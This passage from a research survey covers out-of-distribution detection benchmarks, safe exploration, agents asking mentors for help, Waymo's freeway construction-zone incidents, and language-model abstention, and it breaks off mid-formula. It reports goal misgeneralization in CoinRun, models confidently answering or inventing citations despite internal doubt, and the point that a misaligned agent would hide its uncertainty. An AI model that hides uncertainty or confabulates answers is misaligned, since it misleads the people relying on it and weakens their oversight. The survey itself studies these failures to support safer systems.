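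This brought back the risk of including familiar objects, so they first removed every class that contains an ImageNet class or is contained in one, such as "frozen dessert", which contains "ice cream". They also removed all living things because the category tree handles them inconsistently and, for example, does not list cattle as herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish by eye from ImageNet's. This excluded the viola, which looks like a violin unless the two are side by side. After a six-hour check for mislabelled images, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

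Yang and colleagues compared nine detection scores on 13 types of network. On these images, the newer scores were hardly better than MSP at detecting new classes, but were more sensitive to changes in appearance. The researchers compared new classes with restyled pictures of familiar ones, such as drawings, and matched the two for visual distance from ImageNet. The newer scores detected the restyled pictures more easily than the new classes. In one case, zooming a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's label, but two of the newer scores ranked the image as much less familiar.

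MSP tends to refuse familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, and a test for new classes counts each such refusal as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues found that the newer scores had improved on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more of these images, not by catching more new classes. That change is worse for a user who wants to avoid wrong labels. It also helps to explain why Jaeger and colleagues found no method that reliably beat the simple softmax scores at detecting errors.

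It makes sense to test on both ImageNet-OOD and NINCO, because each covers a gap in the other. ImageNet-OOD has no unfamiliar animals or plants, whereas species make up more than half of NINCO's classes. NINCO's images come from several outside sources, so they may still differ from ImageNet in appearance. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both among its datasets.

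### Shared rules in OpenOOD

Results are hard to compare when each paper uses different test images. Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, fixes the familiar and unfamiliar images for four tests, and they ran about 40 methods on it. They removed images with overlapping classes from several test sets and left out two older sets whose resized images had obvious artefacts. Developers may tune a method's settings only on validation images, whose classes do not appear in the test.

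The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs for some of these methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
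| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |

ReAct limits unusually large feature values before the last layer uses them. ASH sets most values in a late layer to zero and simplifies the rest. LogitNorm changes training so that the network can't lower its loss just by making all its logits larger.

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it is more than 12 points below MSP on both kinds of image. LogitNorm is best on CIFAR-10 but below MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD images. Methods that change the training generally did well on small datasets, and scores added after training did better on large ones. The type of network matters too. ASH and ReAct both did much worse on transformers, probably because their designers developed them on older networks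 like ResNet.

Nearly a decade of work has brought less progress on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points on ImageNet's far-OOD images but by only 2.2 points on the near-OOD ones. Combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, gave the best near-OOD result, 82.2%, and reached 96.1% on far-OOD images. AugMix was not designed for detection, but more varied training images may lead a network to rely less on superficial patterns that unfamiliar images can share.

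The near-OOD figure is closer to the best possible than it looks, because one of the two near-OOD sets is SSB-hard. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show ImageNet objects, and a perfect detector ranks them like other familiar images, the detector's AUROC on that set would be about 79%. Averaging this with 100% on NINCO gives about 90%. The same calculation for the three far-OOD sets gives a limit of about 95%, which ASH has already reached. ASH is unlikely to be perfect on the unfamiliar images, so it probably gets some of its score by rejecting unusual-looking pictures of familiar objects. These limits are rough, since they come from samples of 400 images and OpenOOD's versions of the sets may differ a little.

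### When altered images count as familiar

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a "full-spectrum" test. The unfamiliar images stay the same, but the familiar images now include damaged photographs, drawings and other restyled pictures, and newly collected photographs, all of ImageNet classes. The detector should accept all of these. MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Most other methods also lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. MOS, which first sorts images into groups of related classes, started lower but lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

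Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and that a system which refuses blurred dogs loses the benefit of a classifier that can recognise them. This is convincing when the classifier does recognise them, but the network they used classified only 54% of the enlarged familiar set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary test images. It therefore mislabelled about 46 of every 100 images that the detector was supposed to accept. A detector that refused exactly those images would lose points for refusing them, although it would be doing what Amodei and colleagues wanted.

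MSP's score therefore falls partly because it needlessly refuses altered images that the classifier got right, and partly because it rightly refuses those the classifier got wrong. Reporting the two groups separately would show a developer whether the detector or the classifier is at fault.

### Reading a benchmark result

The full-spectrum test shows how much results depend on which inputs count as unfamiliar. "Near" and "far" also mean different things for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by content, with pictures of objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. ImageNet's near-OOD images are therefore harder partly by definition, and they don't necessarily look more like ImageNet to a person than the far-OOD images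 do.

Benchmark results can also depend on what data the developers used for tuning. ODIN's large gains over MSP, for example, came after tuning on images from each unfamiliar dataset. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, which used separate validation images, ODIN scored 82.9% on near-OOD images and 88.0% on far-OOD images, both lower than MSP's scores. The networks and test images also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. OpenOOD does not fully separate tuning from testing either, because its validation images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets. A method may therefore adapt to how images in that collection look, even though the classes differ.

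Accuracy on familiar inputs also matters, because a method can improve detection while making the classifier worse. On CIFAR-100, Generalized ODIN raised far-OOD AUROC from 77.8% with MSP to 85.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.5%. That is about 280 more errors on every 10,000 familiar images, even if no unfamiliar ones appear. UDG, which trains on outliers, cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%, and its detection was also worse than MSP's. Scores added to an already trained classifier don't change its accuracy, though some, including ASH and nearest neighbours, took far longer to compute than MSP in Zhang and colleagues' timings.

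### Models trained on much of the web

These tests assume a model has learned a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models instead learn from huge collections of images and text, and people can ask them about any object by name. Zhang and colleagues tried one such model, CLIP, on their ImageNet test by giving it the 1,000 class names. It did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, with mixed results on near-OOD ones. But "unfamiliar" here only means outside the 1,000 names. CLIP may have seen thousands of pictures of a flying fox, and it could give the right answer if the list included that name.

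Two benchmarks from 2026 look for inputs that are unfamiliar to these models themselves. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues against looking for new classes, because the models have no fixed list of classes and most developers don't publish their training data. It looks instead for common objects that are hard to notice or have an unusual form, such as something small in the background or a damaged version of a familiar object. Lin, Bai and colleagues reason that captions mostly describe the main subject of a picture, so models learn less about everything else.

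To find such objects, they ran two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, on labelled photographs of everyday scenes and streets. They flagged an object when a model's score for it was very low or another label scored higher. They then asked ten vision-language models whether each object was in the picture, using one question whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no, so guessing would score 50%.

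| Model | Neither model flagged the object | One model flagged it | Both flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

Gemini had the best result on the hardest objects, 73.5%, when it was also asked to analyze step by step. The same instruction made GPT-4o worse, and its accuracy on ordinary objects fell to 78.1%. The models are all from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may do considerably better.

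Accuracy does drop, but unfamiliarity may not be the cause. Lin and colleagues chose the objects because two models had trouble with them, so it isn't surprising that other models do too. A tiny, half-hidden bicycle would be hard to detect however many bicycles a model had been trained on. Some of the photographs come from COCO, a public dataset that developers often use to train such models. Lin and colleagues estimate that the overlap with open models' training data is negligible, but for closed models they infer unfamiliarity from the drop in accuracy, which makes the argument partly circular.

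In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) present OODConceptBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar concepts. It covers 560 phrases in seven categories, including invented things, culturally specific things and pictures whose written text conflicts with what they show. They collected images from web searches and image generators, then used CLIP to remove those close to common ImageNet concepts, leaving 30,752. The 14,285 images that matched their phrases least well form a harder subset.

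In this test, a model "recognises" a concept if the similarity between the image and its phrase is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold separately for each model so that no more than about 5% of ordinary background images would match any of the phrases. Among 37 models released from 2021 to 2025, EVA02-L/14, from 2023, did best, recognising 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the harder one. The best 2025 model recognised 74.3% and 54.4%, though the four models from that year are all versions of a single, smaller design.

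Mislabelled images may distort these results too, as NINCO showed for earlier benchmarks. Luo and colleagues removed unusable files by hand, but they did not check that each image from a web search showed the right thing. The harder set consists of the images that match their phrase least well, so it will tend to contain more of these mistakes, and web images make up a larger share of it (62%, against 48% of the full set). The best model may therefore have been right not to match some of the 40% of images it failed to recognise.

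They also ran the older kind of test on the same images, with a fixed familiar dataset and CLIP's confidence as the score. With the same unfamiliar images in both cases, AUROC was 83% when the familiar inputs were photographs of pets and 40% when they came from CIFAR-100. In the CIFAR-100 test, CLIP tended to be more confident on the supposedly unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. For a model trained on much of the web, AUROC thus depends heavily on which familiar dataset the tester chooses.

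### What the benchmarks leave out

The aim in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was a model that often performs well in new conditions and detects when it doesn't. OODBench and OODConceptBench measure only how well a model performs. They give it no credit for being unsure when it wrongly answers a question about a half-hidden bicycle, and no option to decline. AbstentionBench, a benchmark for language models, does offer that option. OpenOOD's standard tests partly measure whether errors are detected, since a classifier is always wrong about a new class and a good detector flags the input. But they penalise flagging familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, and they do not test calibration.

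None of these tests covers what happens after the warning, including what the person who receives the refused cases does with them and what is lost by stopping.

Amodei and colleagues also hoped for one method that works consistently on speech, images and text. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the same simple score on all three in 2016, but OpenOOD v1.5 covers only images, with language planned for a later version. Zhang and colleagues did one small experiment outside classification, using a network that estimates people's ages from face photographs. They gave it pictures of textures and scenes, which contain no faces. Energy did better than chance on scenes, with an AUROC of 64%, and worse than chance on textures, with 45%. The reverse was true of MSP and the maximum logit.

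## What an agent does when it recognises unfamiliar ground

A classifier that withholds a label leaves the next step to someone else. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, is often partway through a task when it detects an unfamiliar input, and stopping can itself cause harm, for example by letting a helicopter fall.

Amodei and colleagues suggest several things an agent could do after detection:

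- ask a person for information;
- gather information itself, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room;
- experiment where little is at stake, such as trying a possibly dangerous chemical reaction under controlled conditions;
- seek practice, for instance by listening to accented speech;
- fall back on a conservative policy, a way of acting that is safe even if it achieves less.

Asking a human has two drawbacks. If the output is complicated, such as a long transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. Conservative policies already existed in 2016, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no one who had combined them with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

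Gathering information and experimenting both require the agent to act before it understands its situation. This is the problem of safe exploration.

### Six routes to safe exploration

Common exploration methods pick actions at random or assume that untried actions are good, and neither approach avoids danger. Engineers can often work around this with a fixed rule, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for designers to anticipate them all.

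The 2016 paper describes six more general routes. The table applies each to a helicopter that is learning to fly.

| Route | What the helicopter does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive criteria | Accepts a lower average score for a smaller chance of crashing | An estimate of how likely a crash is |
| Demonstrations | Copies a skilled pilot and departs only slightly from the pilot's flying | Recordings of good flights |
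| Simulated exploration | Makes its worst mistakes in a simulator | A simulator that is realistic about crashes |
| Bounded exploration | Experiments freely at high altitude, where there is time to recover | Knowledge of which region is safe |
| Trusted policy oversight | Dives only while a trusted autopilot could still pull out | The autopilot and a model of the helicopter's motion |
| Human oversight | Checks risky manoeuvres with a person first | A person with enough time, and a way to tell which manoeuvres are risky |

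The first route changes what the agent tries to achieve. Suppose one flight plan always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 but has a 0.1% chance of a crash that loses 1,000. The second plan averages about 11 points, so an agent that maximises its average score will choose it, while an agent that maximises its worst-case score will choose the first plan.

Human review helps only if the agent can already detect roughly which of its actions are risky. An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 36,000 in an hour, and a person who needs five seconds to judge each one can check 720 of them, or 2%. If ten of the 36,000 are dangerous and the agent picks which to send at random, the person will see on average 0.2 of the dangerous ones. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, such as hovering if it is an aircraft.

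### Learning to say "I don't know"

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh made this requirement precise in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). In their framework, a learner receives one input at a time and either predicts the answer or says "I don't know", in which case it gets to observe the answer, possibly with some noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two conditions:

1. Every prediction it makes is within ε of the correct value.
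2. The number of times it says "I don't know" stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

The first condition is much stricter than a low average error rate, because it allows no confident mistakes. The second rules out a learner that always abstains.

The simplest such learner memorises. If there are n possible inputs and each always has the same answer, it outputs "I don't know" the first time it meets an input, then stores the answer and repeats it, so it abstains at most n times. A cleaning robot with 12 products and five kinds of surface would ask about at most 60 combinations, and it would not have to damage a carpet to learn which products are unsafe to use on it.

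A learner that knows something about the rule behind the answers can abstain less. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one particular patron is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, so a learner that memorises the outcome for each group could abstain 1,024 times. A learner that knows the form of the rule has only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker to consider. It can keep a list of the pairs that fit what it has seen and predict only when every pair on it gives the same prediction. Each time it abstains and sees what happens, it can rule out at least one pair, so it abstains at most 89 times.

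A learner has to decline to predict more often when outcomes are random. Under a standard bound, it needs 185 flips of a weighted coin to estimate the probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and it has to say "I don't know" on every one of those flips.

These guarantees hold only if the set of inputs is finite or the assumption about the rule is correct. If a third patron can also start fights, the learner in the bar may make confident mistakes. The framework also doesn't specify what an agent should do after an "I don't know". It was developed largely for efficient exploration, in which an agent assumes that anything unknown is highly rewarding and goes to investigate. This is one of the habits that Amodei and colleagues warn about, and it can lead an agent into ground that it has correctly recognised as unfamiliar.

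### Tests in games and simulators

The 2016 paper called for a varied set of toy environments with dangers that a careful agent could predict. Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published eight small ones in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved by one square. Two standard learning agents mastered the training level but often walked into the lava in the test. In another, the agent must reach a goal on an island without ever entering the water, even while learning. It can observe its distance from the water, but the standard agents had no way to treat this distance as a limit, so they had to enter the water to learn about it.

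In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and replace any catastrophic action with a safe one. After about 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden strip of the screen in Pong, the method prevented all of them without slowing learning. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more complicated, it reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The classifier is also a learned model, so it too can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs.

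The method also takes too much human time when catastrophes are rare. If the classifier needs 200 examples and one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a person has to watch two million actions. At one action per second, that is 23 days without a break.

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has 18 main environments, made from three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The agent earns reward for the task and pays a separate cost for touching hazards. In the main experiments, the cost could average at most 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A method that performed fairly well adjusts a penalty λ during training:

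objective = average reward − λ · (average cost − 25)

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once the agent is back below it. Agents trained without a limit earned more reward but had much higher costs. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method meant to keep agents within the limit throughout training, often failed to do so.

Safety Gym became a common test for this kind of learning, and in 2023 Ji, Zhang and colleagues released a larger, maintained successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*. But an agent can touch hazards on 25 of every 1,000 steps and still pass, and it learns what is dangerous by making mistakes. That is reasonable for a robot that bumps into boxes, but it doesn't help with a mistake that the agent can make only once.

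### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies such mistakes, which it calls catastrophes. An agent faces T inputs in turn, and for each one it can act or ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

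The agent never observes these probabilities, so it has to learn from the mentor's demonstrations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar inputs, which they call local generalization. Using the mentor's action for input x′ on a different input x costs at most

L · ‖x − x′‖

in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant.

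Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. With 1,000 requests, the agent can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds a risk of only about 1 in 40,000 on average. But over a million steps the agent will guess wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

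The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy, and occasionally ask the mentor at random to update the weights.
2. On other steps, choose a policy according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
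3. Take that action only if the mentor has already shown the same action on a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise ask.

Step 1 limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and step 3 limits how serious each one can be. Step 3 is a nearest-neighbour detector that also requires the similar input to support the proposed action.

As T grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. The table shows the two bounds after a million steps for inputs described by n numbers, leaving out constants and logarithms.

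| n | Extra risk, T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Share of steps with a request, T^(−1/(4n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

With ten numbers, the agent would have to take 10^42 steps before the second bound fell to 10%. Like the learnability results for detectors, this shows that a guarantee is possible in principle, but the number of steps needed grows very fast with the number of dimensions. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

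An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, added the goal of earning reward in a world where some actions cannot be undone. In their example, an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. No algorithm can do well without outside information. Some earlier guarantees avoided this problem by judging an agent only on the situations it reached, so an agent that chose the wrong door counted as a success because no action behind that door could do better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently. They prove that the average gap in reward and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

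Sometimes no mentor is available. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a result by Plaut and Sarah Liaw for an agent that can either follow its trained policy or abstain for a reward of zero. They assume that the policy does well on fully familiar inputs and that its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. For example, if the reward is 1 at the familiar point and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, acting at a distance of 1.5 is at most 0.5 worse than abstaining. The agent can therefore test its policy a little beyond familiar ground and expand the familiar area over time. This is a version of bounded exploration, and it fails if the reward can drop suddenly.

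### A coin in the wrong place

In these proofs the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Plaut and two colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to rely on real detectors instead. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

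The training data doesn't show whether the goal is the coin or the wall, so asking for help is a sensible response. When a detection score crossed a threshold, the agent asked a mentor, which was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking over 1,000 levels.

Every method did better than never asking, but using the agent's own action probabilities to decide when to ask did clearly worse than asking at random moments. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin, when it had already made its mistake. Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal features, did only about as well as asking at random.

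To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The helper given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, given only the agent's internal features, asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly near ledges, where coins often were. The agent had never needed to see the coin to win, just as Li and colleagues' network had never needed to tell dogs from cats. Its features apparently did not represent the coin, so a detector built on them can't detect that the coin has moved.

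In a follow-up that Plaut reports, Czempin and colleagues (2026) let the mentor finish the level after a single request. An ensemble and Deep SVDD again failed to beat random asking, this time a random choice at the start of each level. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its top action probability was low, which is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) applied to actions. In the other, it asked with a small fixed probability on every step, regardless of what was on the screen.

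The second method works because a stuck agent keeps playing. With a 1% chance of asking per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps asks for help 39% of the time, while one still at the wall after 500 steps has a more than 99% chance of having asked. In effect, the agent asks for help when a task takes unusually long. Plaut points out that this is safe only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, the request would come too late.

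Better training can sometimes remove the need to ask for help. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. This worked because the researchers knew that the coins' location would change.

### Language-model agents that can quit

Language models now use tools such as email and web browsers, so their mistakes can have real consequences. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tested whether such agents would stop when a task became risky. The standard prompt told the agent to give either its next action or a final answer, without mentioning quitting. One alternative added that it could quit at any time. Another required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely.

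They tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, which simulates the tools so that mistakes cause no real harm. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table gives the average change from the standard prompt.

| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit in stated situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The safety gain was larger for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, at 0.64 on average. Models that took the stricter instruction literally would stop during almost any task, because hardly any action is certain to have no bad consequences. Helpfulness barely fell, so the models evidently applied the instruction with some judgement.

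It is less clear that quitting was responsible. Plaut notes that the experiment used only one benchmark and had no comparison prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting. Quitting is also not always safe. An agent that has deleted the old copies of some files but not yet saved the new ones should finish, or at least tell someone. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his methods to train cautious agents, not to detect incautious ones.

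### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Driverless cars face this problem every day. Engineers call their fallback a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the danger when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. To reach it, the car has to detect the problem early enough, find a suitable place to stop, and still be able to steer there. Stopping in a freeway lane risks a crash from behind, and the next lane may be empty because people are working in it.

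The car also has to decide whether to move again. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a moving driverless taxi operated by Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles per hour, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car. His foot wasn't broken. In 2023, a car from a rival company, Cruise, made the opposite mistake in San Francisco. It stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Neither car had detected that a person was underneath it.

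Waymo's remote staff can help a car in difficulty, but a person might need ten seconds to look at the scene and reply. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels about 290 metres in that time, so on a freeway it has to handle much of the difficulty itself.

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) attributes the recall to software that could let the cars enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. Freeway rides began gradually returning in late July.

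On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The department cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

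It isn't publicly clear whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and chose the wrong response. Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that they can both detect such hazards and respond safely. Either failure was possible whether or not construction zones were within the cars' approved operating conditions.

The ban came despite a strong safety record. Sataua reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered by Axios in *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in four cities. Both figures are averages, and construction closures account for a tiny part of the total mileage. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the software keeps changing,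 so many of those miles were driven with earlier versions.

An average also doesn't show how failures cluster. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about how the next driver will read it. Waymo's cars share their software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others, and three of them drove into the closure on Route 101.

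## Getting language models to say they do not know

Language models answer in free text, so most methods designed for classifiers don't apply to them directly. A classifier's softmax gives a probability for each label in a fixed list, while a language model's gives a probability for each possible next token. The top probability can therefore be low when the model has the right answer but could begin it with either "Paris" or "The", and high when the model is inventing a court case in the usual format.

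The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar questions is also unclear. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions based on web pages newer than a cut-off date and counts them as unanswerable. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ended before any of those pages appeared, still scored 19.8% on these questions without a search tool, perhaps by guessing from older information.

A question can also look ordinary but be too hard for the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Only the answer was unfamiliar, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged the question.

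A model can have several reasons to decline, and each calls for a different response.

| Request | Reason to decline | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a drug to give a dog, with the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight | Nobody can answer the question as asked | Ask for the weight |
| The title of a little-known dissertation | An answer exists, but this model does not know it | Say so, or look it up |
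| Instructions for making a nerve agent | The answer would be harmful, whether or not the model knows it | Refuse |

People often use "refusal" for all three, but refusing a harmful request depends on what the model should share, not on what it knows. The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a Meta benchmark that leaves out refusals for safety, policy or copyright reasons.

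Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI probably explains part of the rise.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six scenarios:

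- Answer unknown: there is no agreed answer.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the problem leaves out a necessary detail.
- Underspecified intent: it is unclear what the user is asking.

Kirichenko and colleagues took existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They count a response as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by saying "I don't know", giving a caveat or correcting a false premise. Because the wording varies, another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges each response. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

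The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. If the judge randomly misread 12% of answers and 12% of abstentions, a model with a true recall of 80% would score 73%, and one with 40% would score 42%. Random mistakes would make models look more alike, but a judge that regularly misread one model's style could create a false difference between models.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found nearly perfect recall on one set of questions with unknown answers, but near-zero recall on medical cases with missing details. Increasing model size barely improved recall. Llama 3.1's average recall was almost the same with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as with 405 billion.

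Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on the mathematics and science questions that such training is meant to help with. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

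Another comparison followed a model called Tülu through its training. Recall mostly rose as the model learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then fell when the developers began rewarding answers that a program could check. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

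Reasoning models often express doubt while working on an unanswerable question and then give a definite answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using 1,000 flawed mathematics problems, most of which were missing information or contained unrealistic conditions. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. When they did not, they either invented the missing details or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

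Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it answered "I don't know" at at least one interruption. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell solvable problems from flawed ones. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most models.

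So the information was often present but unused, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent's features apparently did not represent the coin. But the classifier may have had an easy task, because its training and test problems came from the same artificially altered collection, and it could have relied partly on traces of the alterations.

By monitoring the signal and nudging the model towards abstaining, Liu and colleagues still raised abstention on flawed problems from 17% to 61% for their weakest model and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two percentage points for both.

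### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers train and test them. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can't work out facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a classic estimate by Alan Turing suggests that about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model. Their lower limit on the error rate uses this idea:

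error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

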